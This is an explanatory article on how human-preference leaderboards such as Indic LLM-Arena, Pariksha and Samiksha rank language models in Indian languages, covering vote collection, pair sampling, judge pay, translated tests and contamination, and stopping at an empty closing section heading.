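# Human-preference leaderboards for language models in Indian languages, and how many judgements a ranking needs

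## What is a human-preference leaderboard, and why build one for Indian languages?

A human-preference leaderboard ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to which answers people prefer. A person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Other people do the same for other prompts and pairs of models, and a statistical method turns their choices into a ranking. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to write down the correct answers in advance, but this also causes many of its problems.

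The best-known ranking of this kind, LMArena, takes votes from anyone who visits its website. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, announced an Indian counterpart in November 2025, and *Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025) credits LMArena as the inspiration. *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) and *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) instead used paid native speakers as judges. These projects use "Indic" to include Dravidian languages such as Tamil and Telugu, although linguists often keep the word for Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Bengali.

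### One prompt, two answers, one vote

Khan gives an example of the sort of prompt the Indian site is meant for. A user types "Bhai, woh naya restaurant ka review accha hai kya?" ("Brother, are the reviews of that new restaurant any good?"), then asks "Wahan Andhra meals milta hai?" ("Does it serve Andhra meals?"). Andhra meals are rice platters from a southern state. The grammar is Hindi, but "restaurant", "review" and "meals" are English, and everything is in Latin letters rather than Devanagari, the Hindi script. Using two languages in one sentence like this is called code-mixing, and the Hindi-English variety is called Hinglish.

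The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B, without revealing which company made which. One prompt with two answers is a comparison (some platforms call it a battle). Suppose Model A replies in the same casual Hinglish and asks which restaurant the user means, while Model B writes a paragraph of stiff, formal Hindi praising a restaurant it can't identify. The user will probably choose A, and that choice is a judgement. Someone else might prefer B for its politeness. To measure how often people disagree, a project can show the same comparison to several people, so one comparison may collect several judgements.

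A user who prefers neither answer records a tie. Some sites split ties into "both good" and "both bad", which shows what the user thought of the answers but does not rank either model above the other.

A single vote is very weak evidence about which of two models is better, so the Indian site collects thousands of votes. It then ranks the systems using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system a single strength score. These scores are relative, so if every system wrote poor Assamese, one would still come first in Assamese. To grade a system independently of its competitors, a project needs standalone rating, in which a judge scores one answer by itself against a list of criteria. Bhat and colleagues collected both comparisons and standalone ratings.

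### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

The older way to rank models is to give them a test with fixed correct answers. MMLU, a widely used English example, consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Every model answers the same questions, a program can mark the answers in minutes, and anyone can repeat the test later. This method is hard to improve on for arithmetic or exam knowledge. If people voted on the answers instead, a confident wrong answer might well win.

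Requests for advice, by contrast, have no answer key. Among the prompts that Bhat and colleagues gathered, a Marathi speaker who was interested in computers, but whose family wanted them to become a doctor, asked how to decide. A Hindi speaker asked how to plan meals for a household where people of every age like different food. Two good answers to either question might not share a single recommendation, and a bad answer might contain nothing false. A good answer uses language the reader can follow, gives advice they can act on, and has a tone that suits someone who has to go on living with that family.

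Some everyday questions have a correct answer. A Punjabi speaker in the same collection, for example, asked which institution to contact about a late pension. A wrong answer can still be pleasant to read, and a voter will notice the error only if they happen to know the right institution.

Researchers have tried to mark open-ended answers automatically, usually with software that measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) used four models to turn English answers into Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters, then scored the results by their similarity to the English. One model sometimes returned the English unchanged. In the Telugu set, these copies scored a perfect 1.0, while the model's actual Telugu output averaged about 0.67. Any Telugu reader would have noticed the copies at once. Sharma and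 colleagues added a rule that gives copies zero, which is easy enough, but it is much harder to write a rule for an answer that uses Telugu words in English sentence patterns, or one that addresses an elder too casually.

### What is particular to India

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists the country's officially recognised languages. According to the Central Institute of Indian Languages (CIIL), it began with fourteen languages, added Sindhi in 1967 and Konkani, Manipuri and Nepali in 1992, and later reached 22 with Bodo, Dogri, Maithili and Santali. Developers who promise to cover India usually target these "scheduled" languages. The 2011 census, in its *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues*, groups 270 mother tongues under 121 languages, 99 of which are outside the schedule.

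Many of these languages have their own scripts, but people often type them in Latin letters. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. In the sample they drew for testing models, however, less than half of the Kannada and Marathi messages were. There is also no standard spelling in Latin letters. One person wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", leaving out several vowels, to ask what one should and should not do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated this as too vague to classify, though it had no difficulty with a similar question in Marathi written in Devanagari.

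People also code-mix, writing Indian languages and English together in Latin letters. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to character limits, phonetic typing on phones and convenience, and its survey of earlier test sets shows that most used only native scripts. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) noticed that models asked for mixed Hindi and English often used some Devanagari, where people chatting informally would mostly stay in Latin letters. Voters can prefer the other answer when faultless Hindi looks odd in an unexpected script, which a comprehension test doesn't measure.

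For some questions, a good answer depends on where the person lives. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions about daily life to five people in each of five Indian regions. They accepted an answer for a region when at least four of its five people agreed. The accepted answer for the most common gift to new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. When asked when shops offer discounts, people in the East named the festival of Durga Puja and people in the North named Diwali. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but the answer was the same in every region for only 52 of those (39.4%).

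That figure probably makes India look more divided than it is. Five people are a small sample of a region with hundreds of millions of inhabitants, and the rule for agreement was so strict that "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about festive clothing. Even so, a single answer key for "India" would be wrong for some people on many questions. Khan makes a similar point about housewarming gifts, where a bottle of wine is a Western suggestion and sweets or an idol of the god Ganesha would be better. But the idol suits a Hindu household and could be awkward in a Muslim or Christian one.

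Developers publish little multilingual testing of their own models. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) checked 23 recent model releases and found that 35% reported no multilingual test. The commitments launched at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 include multilingual evaluation by model providers, but they are nonbinding (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, 2026). Meanwhile, outside testing has grown. In August 2026, AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks launched another platform to test AI systems on Indian accents, dialects and conditions (Rediff, *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts*, 2026).

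### The case against translated tests

A cheap way to test a model in Tamil is to translate an English test. The Indic LLM Leaderboard, described in *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025), did this for seven Indian languages with MMLU and other well-known English test sets. The practice is common in other languages too. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 56% of the pairings of a dataset with a language were translated from English. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of benchmarks were not translated. Much of this apparent conflict may come from the counting. Wu's team counted papers, while Uppadhyay's team counted a dataset once for each language, so a single translated dataset could count dozens of times.

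One objection to translated tests is that they lack local context. MMLU contains questions on American law and history, which remain about America when translated into Tamil. A model can do well on them without knowing anything about Indian tenancy or Pongal. Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters for Chinese. Scores on a test written in China had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements of the same models, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while scores on two translated tests had correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. This evidence covers only one language and a handful of tests. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) add in *Gold vs. Translation* that earlier comparisons of this kind did not account for strong models doing well on nearly everything.

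Even questions written locally may not measure skill in a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared models' scores on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from the countries concerned, with their LMArena rankings, and found a slightly to moderately negative correlation. The paper concludes that such tests track reasoning and factual recall more than language skill. This argument assumes that LMArena's votes are the better measure, which someone who cares mainly about correct facts need not accept.

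The second objection is contamination, in which test questions and their answers leak into a model's training text and the model then scores well from memory. To check for this, Uppadhyay and colleagues had a language model reword each question nine ways and tested whether seven models did better on the original wording than on the new ones. This warning sign appeared in 67.9% of the combinations of model and language on PAWS-X, an older test of recognising paraphrases, and in 45.5% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. It appeared in none on MILU, a newer test in Indian languages.

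Age seems to matter more here than translation, because Global MMLU, a recent translated set, came out at only 1.7%. But the check compares wordings, so it would probably miss a model that learned an answer through another language and has no special memory of the original wording. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four models trained on Arabic versions of test questions then scored higher on the English originals. Prompts that users invent on the spot avoid most of this problem, and they have no answer key, so there is less to memorise.

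### The other side: fair stand-ins and expert marking

Translated tests can still rank models usefully in some subjects. Thellmann and colleagues ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on locally written tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where the local test covered ordinary school and university subjects, the two tests could rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation as high as 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.51 for facts about Sweden, though the format may explain part of the drop, since this was the only test without multiple-choice answers. The study included no Indian language, but a similar pattern is plausible in India. A translated physics exam should show fairly well which models know physics, but it would be a poor test of whether they understand a family quarrel in Lucknow.

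A more serious challenge to preference voting appeared a week before AI4Bharat announced its site. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions on Indian culture and daily life, which 261 Indian experts helped to create in 12 languages, including Hinglish. The questions are not translated from English, and the test does not use votes. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth points in proportion to its importance. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

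IndQA suggests that open questions can be marked. Even when there is no single correct answer, an expert can often say what any decent answer must mention and what it must avoid. IndQA also gives an absolute score, which votes do not. But the expert has to foresee what matters, and the score depends on the expert's list and on the grader's ability to read Odia or Punjabi.

OpenAI warns that IndQA's questions differ between languages, so a model that scores higher in Hindi than in Telugu is not necessarily better at Hindi. It also warns that it kept only questions that most of its own strongest models failed at the time, which may put its models at a disadvantage against competitors. IndQA is therefore better suited to tracking one family of models over time than to comparing models from different companies.

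### Who does the judging

Most arguments about preference rankings are about the voters. On an open site, these are unpaid volunteers who ask questions they want answered, and only they know what they meant. But the organisers have little control over who votes, in which language, or how carefully voters read the responses.

A project that recruits and pays native speakers can make sure that Assamese has as many judges as Hindi, train them and give them the same prompts. Bhat and colleagues recruited through Karya, an Indian organisation that offers digital work to people in rural and poor communities. Such judges are good at telling whether a sentence sounds natural. But they are not doctors or lawyers, and a pilot showed that they struggled to say whether an answer was factually correct, so the researchers instead asked how far they would trust it.

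Subject experts can catch errors such as a wrong dose or a repealed law. Bhat and colleagues worked with experts from civil-society organisations in health, law, finance and education, who helped decide which topics mattered and what a good answer looks like. These organisations had too little time to provide tens of thousands of judgements, so the paid speakers did most of the judging.

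## How does an open voting site for Indian languages work?

An open voting site relies on visitors to ask their own questions and judge the answers, instead of hiring judges and preparing questions. Indic LLM-Arena, which AI4Bharat opened on 10 November 2025, is the main attempt at such a site for Indian languages. It is based on LMArena, which has published far more about how it works and is therefore the best guide to what the Indian site has to get right.

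### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor enters a prompt in any language or mix of languages, and transliteration lets people type Indian languages on a Latin keyboard. Khan also mentions spoken prompts, but in the roadmap the first phase is text only and voice comes in the second, so speech may have started as a way to dictate text. The visitor then chooses between two unnamed models or flags a tie. The models are unnamed so that nobody can simply vote for a favourite company.

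Analytics Vidhya's *We Judged AI Models for Indian Experiences with the all-new Indic LLM-Arena* (2025) describes the site's direct, compare and random modes, with limits for users without an account. Only blind votes between two models are useful for a ranking of this kind, so some of the site's traffic probably doesn't contribute to it.

AI4Bharat plans three phases. The first, live at launch, handles text in several Indian languages, including code-mixed text. The second adds images and audio. In the third, models will carry out longer tasks, such as working through large PDF documents, searching the web and using other software. Judging gets harder in the later phases. A voter can easily tell that a reply is in stiff Hindi, but must read a long land-records file to judge a summary of it.

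Khan also promises separate rankings by language, subject and type of task, and the release of all anonymised data and code. The language rankings matter most to someone choosing a model for Odia, who would learn little from an all-India ranking based mostly on Hindi votes. Outsiders could use the data to check whether most of the votes were in Hindi.

The site also says it aims to address safety problems, including caste stereotypes and misinformation that sets religious communities against each other. Voting seems poorly suited to this, because someone who asks for a rumour about the neighbours may well prefer the model that supplies one. Fixed tests look more promising, and the same group is building some. In June 2026, Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* reported that Khan was working on a suite called IndicLLMSuite, which tests safety as well as everyday requests such as how to apply for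 a licence. One question behind the work is whether models recognise scams involving UPI, India's instant payment system.

### Thirteen months without a ranking

The site had no public ranking when it opened. Khan wrote that one would follow soon, "once we have sufficient votes to reduce statistical uncertainty". As of 6 December 2026, almost thirteen months later, there was no sign of a published ranking, or of the vote, model and language counts that normally accompany one.

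The site may have no published ranking because votes have come in slowly, or because the team has moved on to other work. Waiting is better than publishing an order that the next few hundred votes would overturn. But the site could publish a running count of votes by language without that risk, and readers could then see whether it is close to a ranking or has stalled.

Money for computing is probably not the main obstacle. According to NE Herald's *Expanding AI infrastructure in India*, Google provides cloud credits, while AI4Bharat runs the site independently. Google also makes the Gemini models, which compete with others that such a site would rank, but AI4Bharat has disclosed Google's support from the start. Banerjee and Saha (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI leaderboards generally lack independent governance and conflict-of-interest rules, and that India has good tests but no trusted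 body to bring the results together. The 58 AI practitioners they consulted consistently preferred formal governance and disclosure of conflicts. That is evidence of what would make people trust a ranking, not of what would make it accurate.

### How the original site chooses pairs

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site worked in its first year. The site suggested no prompts. Users could keep chatting with two models until they had a favourite, or they could choose "tie" or "both are bad". They learned the models' names only after voting. In return, they could use more than 50 models for free, including some that normally cost money.

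The site has to decide which two models to show. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, explains that the organisers first used earlier test results to set up matches they expected to be strong, then switched to giving every pair the same chance. Both methods waste votes, because if one model beats another nine times out of ten, the five-hundredth vote on that pair adds almost no information.

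Chiang and colleagues therefore developed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would teach the most. Suppose a pair has *n* votes so far, and *s* measures how much its results vary. The uncertainty about its win rate is roughly *s*/√*n*, and one more vote would reduce this to *s*/√(*n* + 1). The site shows each pair with a probability proportional to the difference:

*s*/√*n* − *s*/√(*n* + 1)

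Suppose two pairs have the same *s*, but one has 100 votes and the other has 400. The difference is about 0.0005*s* for the first pair and 0.00006*s* for the second, so the site would show the first pair about eight times as often. When it computes scores, it weights each vote to cancel out this uneven sampling.

To rank models by language, an Indian site would have to change the rule to count votes separately for each language. If it pooled all its votes, a pair with thousands of Hindi votes would look settled even if nobody had compared the two models in Santali. Most of the separate counts would start near zero.

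The site also needs a policy on which models may enter. The policy LMSYS (2024) published limits the public ranking to models that other people can download, use through a programming interface or use as a finished service. New models receive blind votes before they get a rank. LMArena tells its users that companies can also test unreleased models under codenames. AI4Bharat simply invites developers to get in touch.

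### How it checks the votes

Users can easily break a model's anonymity by asking who made it. Chiang and colleagues used a list of keywords, such as "Claude" and "OpenAI", to remove conversations that revealed a model's identity. They also ran an automatic moderation tool, which flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. A site for Indian languages would need a keyword list with the same names in every script people might use.

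Detecting voters who click at random, or who want to push one model up, is harder. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. If 99 people have already compared two models and only 9 preferred the second, a new vote for the second gets a value of (1 + 9)/(1 + 99), or 0.10, meaning that a result this unusual should turn up about one time in ten. One such vote isn't suspicious, but five in a row from the same internet address, combined by a standard statistical test, give a probability of about 0.01, and the address starts to look odd.

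The test assumes that an honest new voter votes much like earlier voters, which is reasonable if they all ask similar things in similar languages. But if a model writes poor English and excellent Tamil, a Tamil speaker who keeps choosing it would have good reason to disagree with a mostly English-speaking crowd, and could look like a cheat. Comparing Tamil votes only with other Tamil votes would fix this, once there were enough of them.

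In May 2025, the site changed what counts as a vote by launching an interface that lets people continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then take over, and both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. In data from April to July 2025, LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, while one session had 118 votes. The later votes changed the scores. Google's Gemini models did worse when continuing a conversation, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better.

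In May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. The site now corrects for both effects. It could find them because it has millions of votes to search for patterns, far more than a new site with a few thousand votes in each language.

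### Indian languages on the global site

One reason not to rely on the global site's votes from India is that few of them may be in Indian languages. Of the roughly 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, 77% came from English conversations and 5% from Chinese ones, and every other language had less than 2%. By mid-2025, English's share had fallen to slightly more than half of the conversations, which covered over 100 languages, according to LMArena.

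The site also has to identify the language of each conversation. A 2024 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, used labels from a software package called polyglot, which inferred one language per conversation. One label is fine for a conversation in French, but a question in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, has no obvious single label, so votes on it could easily be counted under the wrong language or under none.

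The site uses a language model to sort prompts into categories such as mathematics and creative writing. When it switched to a stricter model, the share of prompts in the "instruction following" category fell substantially, and LMArena attributes most of the fall to the switch. A language ranking built on automatic labels could also shift when the labelling software changes, even if people type the same prompts.

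As of 6 December 2026, the global site showed no sign of a separate ranking for Hindi or any other Indian language, so there is no vote count to report. Arena added dozens of models and several new kinds of leaderboard between late April and October 2026, but recorded no new ranking for an Indian language.

LMArena's French ranking suggests what a Hindi one might look like. On 15 December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed 51,497 French votes for 176 models. Ten days earlier, the site's overall text ranking had 4,722,035 votes for 280 models, so French made up about 1% of the votes. The leading model in French had 377 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd. The overall leader had 13,801 votes and a range of 1st to 2nd. Since the ranking is this imprecise for a major world language, we can't expect a better one for Kannada or Assamese as a by-product of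 general voting.

### What Basque speakers collected in two weeks

A smaller language can do better if its speakers organise. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a voting site that Sainz, Perez and colleagues ran for 14 days in Basque. The language has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. About 1,680 people gave 12,890 judgements, an average of between seven and eight each.

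The researchers wanted to know how best to teach Basque to an existing model. They compared 18 small models (Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and 17 versions they had trained in different ways), a larger model of their own, and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the list was short, each model took part in far more comparisons than the average model in the French ranking.

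| Ranking | Judgements | Models | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global site, all languages, December 2025 | 4,722,035 | 280 | about 33,700 |
| Global site, French, December 2025 | 51,497 | 176 | about 590 |
| Basque site, 14 days | 12,890 | 21 | about 1,230 |

(Each judgement counts once for both of the models in it.)

Participants on the Basque site also judged the content and the language quality of the two answers separately, because some models gave sensible answers in broken Basque. If the two verdicts conflicted, participants then chose which answer was better overall. The same method would suit many Indian languages, where a single vote can't show whether people disliked a model's advice or its grammar.

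Voters had to register and state their education and their level of Basque. Most had a university degree and spoke the language natively or very well. The organisers therefore had far more information about their voters than an anonymous site collects, but the group was not representative of Basque speakers. The organisers also offered prizes based on activity, which brought in more votes but also attracted people who clicked through as many comparisons as they could to win a prize. Sainz and colleagues used simple rules and manual checks to find these people and ban them.

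Training on ordinary Basque text raised a model's score by more than 300 points in some cases, a difference that doesn't take many votes to detect. The larger Basque model came close to the two commercial ones. The gaps between the leading commercial models in Marathi would probably be much smaller, so ranking them would take more votes.

A site that serves every Indian language at once could take a long time to collect enough votes for each, even though many of these languages have far more speakers than Basque. In early 2024 the global site received between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day. If Indic LLM-Arena received 1,000 a day, spread evenly over the 22 scheduled languages, each would get about 45 and would need more than nine months to reach the Basque total. In practice the votes would be uneven, so Hindi would reach that total much sooner and Bodo might never reach it. A two-week campaign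 for one language at a time, with a short list of models and support from a local university or newspaper, seems more likely to work.

### Voice of India

AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched another public platform, Voice of India, in August 2026. Its best-documented part is a fixed test of speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text, rather than a voting site. Josh Talks (2026) describes the material as unscripted telephone conversations from across India, with each speaker on a separate channel. The test covers 15 languages. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* gives scores for 13 systems, all on the same 536 hours of audio.

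The usual measure for such a test is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For Indian speech, this can count correct words as errors, because a system might write an English word like "doctor" in either Devanagari or Latin letters, and both are correct. Native-speaking linguists therefore list the acceptable spellings in advance, and the program accepts any of them. Nobody votes, and the same transcript always gets the same score.

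Text-to-speech has no correct answer to check against, so evaluations rely on people's preferences. Josh Talks publishes blind evaluations in which people rate commercial text-to-speech systems in Indian languages, and lists them separately from the Voice of India benchmark. Rediff reports that the wider platform is also meant to assess language models, the reading of documents in Indian scripts, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning. How the platform will score these is less clear. Legal questions could have an answer key, but cultural appropriateness would be hard to score without asking people.

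Josh Talks also sells voice recordings to AI companies. A system trained on those recordings might have an advantage over competitors because the test audio resembles its training data, even if Josh Talks never sold any of the test recordings. The company could reduce this concern by saying which of the systems it tests come from its customers.

### What open voting buys, and what it costs

The main strength of an open site is that users write the prompts, so nobody has to guess what people in Lucknow or Madurai want to know. LMArena argues that changing prompts and rotating users also reduce bias. That is plausible for bias from a test writer, who no longer decides which questions are important, but it does not address bias from who chooses to visit the site.

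Votes are also cheap to collect because the voter's reward is a free answer. Another thousand votes cost the organisers only the computing for two thousand answers and some checking. A project with paid judges has to find and train people, then pay them for every judgement. This is why only open sites have reached millions of votes.

The organisers of an open site can't choose who votes, or ask for more questions about crop insurance and fewer about Python code. Khan gives the example of a farmer in rural Maharashtra whom current models may fail, but a student in Pune with a laptop is much more likely to find the site. The organisers couldn't learn what the farmer needs from students' votes, even if they had thousands of them.

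Each prompt normally gets only one vote, from the person who wrote it. When two Telugu speakers prefer different models, the organisers can't tell whether the speakers disagree about what makes a good answer or just wrote different prompts.

Some sites restrict who can vote. The company Deccan AI runs VoxClash, a ranking of Indian text-to-speech systems, and counts votes only from native speakers it has approved. They hear two clips of the same script and choose the one that sounds more natural, or answer "both" or "neither". Everyone therefore judges the same kind of material, and the company knows which languages its raters speak. However, the company writes the scripts, so the ranking covers only what it thought to include. The Basque approach combines open prompts with registered voters, which keeps more of the advantages of both open and restricted voting, though each extra registration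 question probably drives some people away.

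## What have paid native speakers' judgements shown?

The two main studies that hired native speakers as judges are Pariksha, from 2024, and Samiksha, which began with a small healthcare pilot in 2025 and published its full report in 2026. Microsoft researchers and Karya worked together on both. Pariksha produced a fairly clear order of models, but newer models have since replaced all of them. Samiksha is larger, but its two human rankings disagree sharply about GPT-5, the best-known model in the study.

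### Who the judges are and what they earn

Karya recruits the judges, trains them and sends them tasks through a smartphone app. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025), 134,565 people had joined by January 2026, and 58.1% of them were women. Karya had paid its workers $3.2 million, or about $24 per person who had joined. The work is probably occasional extra income for most of them, although one data checker in Assam had earned $1,500.

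Pariksha's judges earned Rs 10 per item, or about Rs 120 an hour at roughly five minutes per item. Watts and colleagues describe Karya's pay as several times the Indian minimum wage. In mid-2025, Samiksha's healthcare pilot paid Rs 10 for writing a question and Rs 20 for evaluating an answer, according to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025).

The judges in a particular study may not resemble Karya's whole workforce. The healthcare pilot had 15 workers aged 19 to 36. Fourteen had studied at university, and all used chatbots regularly. The full study seems to have included less experienced people, because its training began with an explanation of what a chatbot is. For Pariksha, Watts and colleagues recorded only that the judges were native speakers, so nobody can check whether older or less educated judges preferred different models.

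### Pariksha: every pair on every prompt

In a pilot that ended in March 2024, Watts and colleagues collected most of their prompts in English, translated them with software and had native speakers check the translations. For the main round, native speakers wrote the prompts in their own languages. Each of ten languages had 20 prompts: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One finance prompt was about the difference between a debit card and a credit card. A Kannada prompt was about why film actors don't become prominent politicians in Karnataka, although they do in neighbouring states.

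The study covered 30 models. Many of them handled only one Indian language, so each language had between 12 and 15 models, except Hindi, which had 20. The researchers compared every pair of models on every prompt. In Telugu, for example, 15 models form 105 pairs, so 20 prompts gave 2,100 comparisons. The researchers then repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the two answers swapped, to see whether the judgements changed, which brought the Telugu total to 2,310. The total for all ten languages was 21,690.

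Judges read the prompt and two answers from unnamed models on a phone, then chose the better answer or a tie. They also had to record a spoken reason lasting 20 to 35 seconds. This probably discouraged careless clicking, because a judge who hadn't read the answers would struggle to talk about them for that long. Judges were told to choose a tie only if necessary, for instance when both answers were rubbish, and to pick the better one if both were good.

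Three people judged each comparison, and the majority decided. If all three disagreed, the researchers counted a tie. That makes 65,070 judgements, which come to about Rs 650,000 at Rs 10 each (less than $8,000 at the time) and some 5,400 hours of work. Judges also rated answers one at a time, and Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* reports that all 90,000 or so human evaluations took three weeks. An organiser with a modest budget could therefore afford a study of this size if somebody had already recruited and trained the workers.

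For the standalone ratings, an answer could earn up to two points for its language, two for doing what the prompt asked and one for containing nothing made up. Judges had to search online to check the facts. Most of those who gave feedback found rating answers this way slower and harder than choosing between two answers. They also said the grammar in Odia and Tamil answers was often so poor that they were hard to read.

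### The order of models in 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4o came first in seven of the ten languages, and Meta's Llama-3 70B came first in Kannada, Tamil and Telugu. Most of the Indian models were small, freely available models that their developers had trained further on Indian-language text. These generally ranked in the middle, and the original small models ranked at the bottom.

Fine-tuning sometimes made a very large difference. In Kannada, an Indian model called AryaBhatta-GemmaOrca came second, while Gemma 7B, the Google model it builds on, came twelfth out of 14. AryaBhatta-GemmaOrca led by 439 points on the Elo scale (the chess rating scale usually used for such scores), so it would be expected to win about 93% of comparisons between the two. GPT-4o came fourth in Kannada, behind two such fine-tuned models.

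The benefit was much less certain when developers started from a better model. AryaBhatta-Llama3GenZ, which builds on the newer Llama-3 8B, ranked above that model in six languages and below it in the other four. This suggests that extra Indian text helps most when the original model can barely write the language. It also means that a small Indian model's lead over the model it was built on can disappear when the next generation of general models is released.

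Watts and colleagues reviewed some of the judgements and found that people tended to prefer friendly answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples. In 2024, the standalone ratings broadly agreed with the comparisons, with GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B near the top and the small general models at the bottom.

### Samiksha: asking local organisations first

Pariksha's main weakness was its small number of prompts. Twenty questions can't cover what Kannada speakers want to know, and all 2,310 Telugu comparisons reused the same 300 answers. But when every pair of models has to be compared on every prompt, each new prompt adds about a hundred comparisons per language, so the researchers could not simply write hundreds more.

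Bhat and colleagues began by interviewing 14 civil-society organisations that work in health, law, finance or education. Half of them already ran chatbots and could describe what people ask. The researchers used these interviews to draw up eight themes for each subject, such as maternal health, insurance, property and inheritance, and career guidance.

Karya then asked native speakers to write questions on these themes that they would put to an expert or a chatbot. Language experts rejected any that were too general, sounded like exam questions or copied the examples from the training. The result was 23,785 questions in Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Indian English, with an average of 540 for each subject in each language.

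*The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, the study's third partner, gives an example of what the researchers hoped to catch. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her, and asks how she can be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, names the relevant law and tells her how to apply to a magistrate. The answer would pass a fact check, but it ignores her dilemma and isn't in the language she used. A better one might give her the number of a women's helpline, or explain that, without jailing her husband, a court can order him not to harm her.

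Seventeen models answered the questions, and people judged 14 of them. The researchers left out the other three because their answers were often unusable; one answered in Latin letters, and another repeated the prompt. To keep the questions from leaking to AI companies, they chose models they could download, except for GPT-5. The rankings therefore don't include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which an Indian company choosing a chatbot would probably want to consider. Two of the 14 models, Krutrim-2 and Sarvam-M, were built specifically for India.

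### Two human rankings that disagree

In Samiksha's standalone ratings, a judge scored an answer from 1 to 3 on each of four criteria: its content, its language, whether they would trust it and whether it showed an understanding of their local context. For content and language, an answer with no listed problem got 3, one with a single problem got 2 and one with more got 1. Suppose an answer has complete content and shows an understanding of the local context, but contains spelling mistakes, and the judge would trust it only after checking. It gets 3 for content, 2 for language, 2 for trust and 3 for local context, an average of 2.5.

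By this method, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with 2.68, and GPT-5 came last with about 2.43. The exact winner is a little uncertain, because a later passage in the report names a different version of Qwen3-235B as the leader in all four subjects. Over the four questions, the gap between first and last adds up to one point, equivalent to one extra problem per answer, such as poor grammar. That is a noticeable difference, but it doesn't mean GPT-5's answers were mostly bad.

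Google's Gemma-3-27B scored highest for language, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest for local context. Local context also had the largest gap between the best and worst models, at 0.30.

Judges compared two answers at a time and chose the first, the second, "both good" or "both bad". Gemma-3-27B came first, GPT-5 a close second and Qwen3-Next-Instruct third. Aya-expanse-32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, came last. Gemma won 54.5% of its comparisons and Aya won 28.1%. Nearly a quarter of the comparisons ended in a tie, so if ties don't count as wins, an average model would win only about 38% rather than 50%, which would put Gemma about 16 points above average.

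GPT-5 was thus the worst of 14 models in the standalone ratings and the second best in the comparisons, although both methods used the same kind of judges and the same collection of questions. In the standalone ratings, it didn't reach the top five in any of the 11 languages, but in the comparisons it came first in Kannada and Telugu. Qwen3-235B-Instruct led the standalone ratings but was not among the top three in the comparisons. Aya was the only model that did badly by both methods.

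The judges' overall satisfaction is also puzzling. They chose "both bad" in 23.8% of comparisons and "both good" in only 0.6%, yet the average standalone score was 2.57 out of 3. Bhat and colleagues take the "both bad" verdicts as a sign that models often struggle, but if so many answers were bad, the standalone scores should have been lower. Perhaps people are stricter when comparing two answers, or perhaps some chose "both bad" whenever they couldn't decide. The 23.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that about a quarter of the questions went without a decent answer.

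### Differences between languages and subjects

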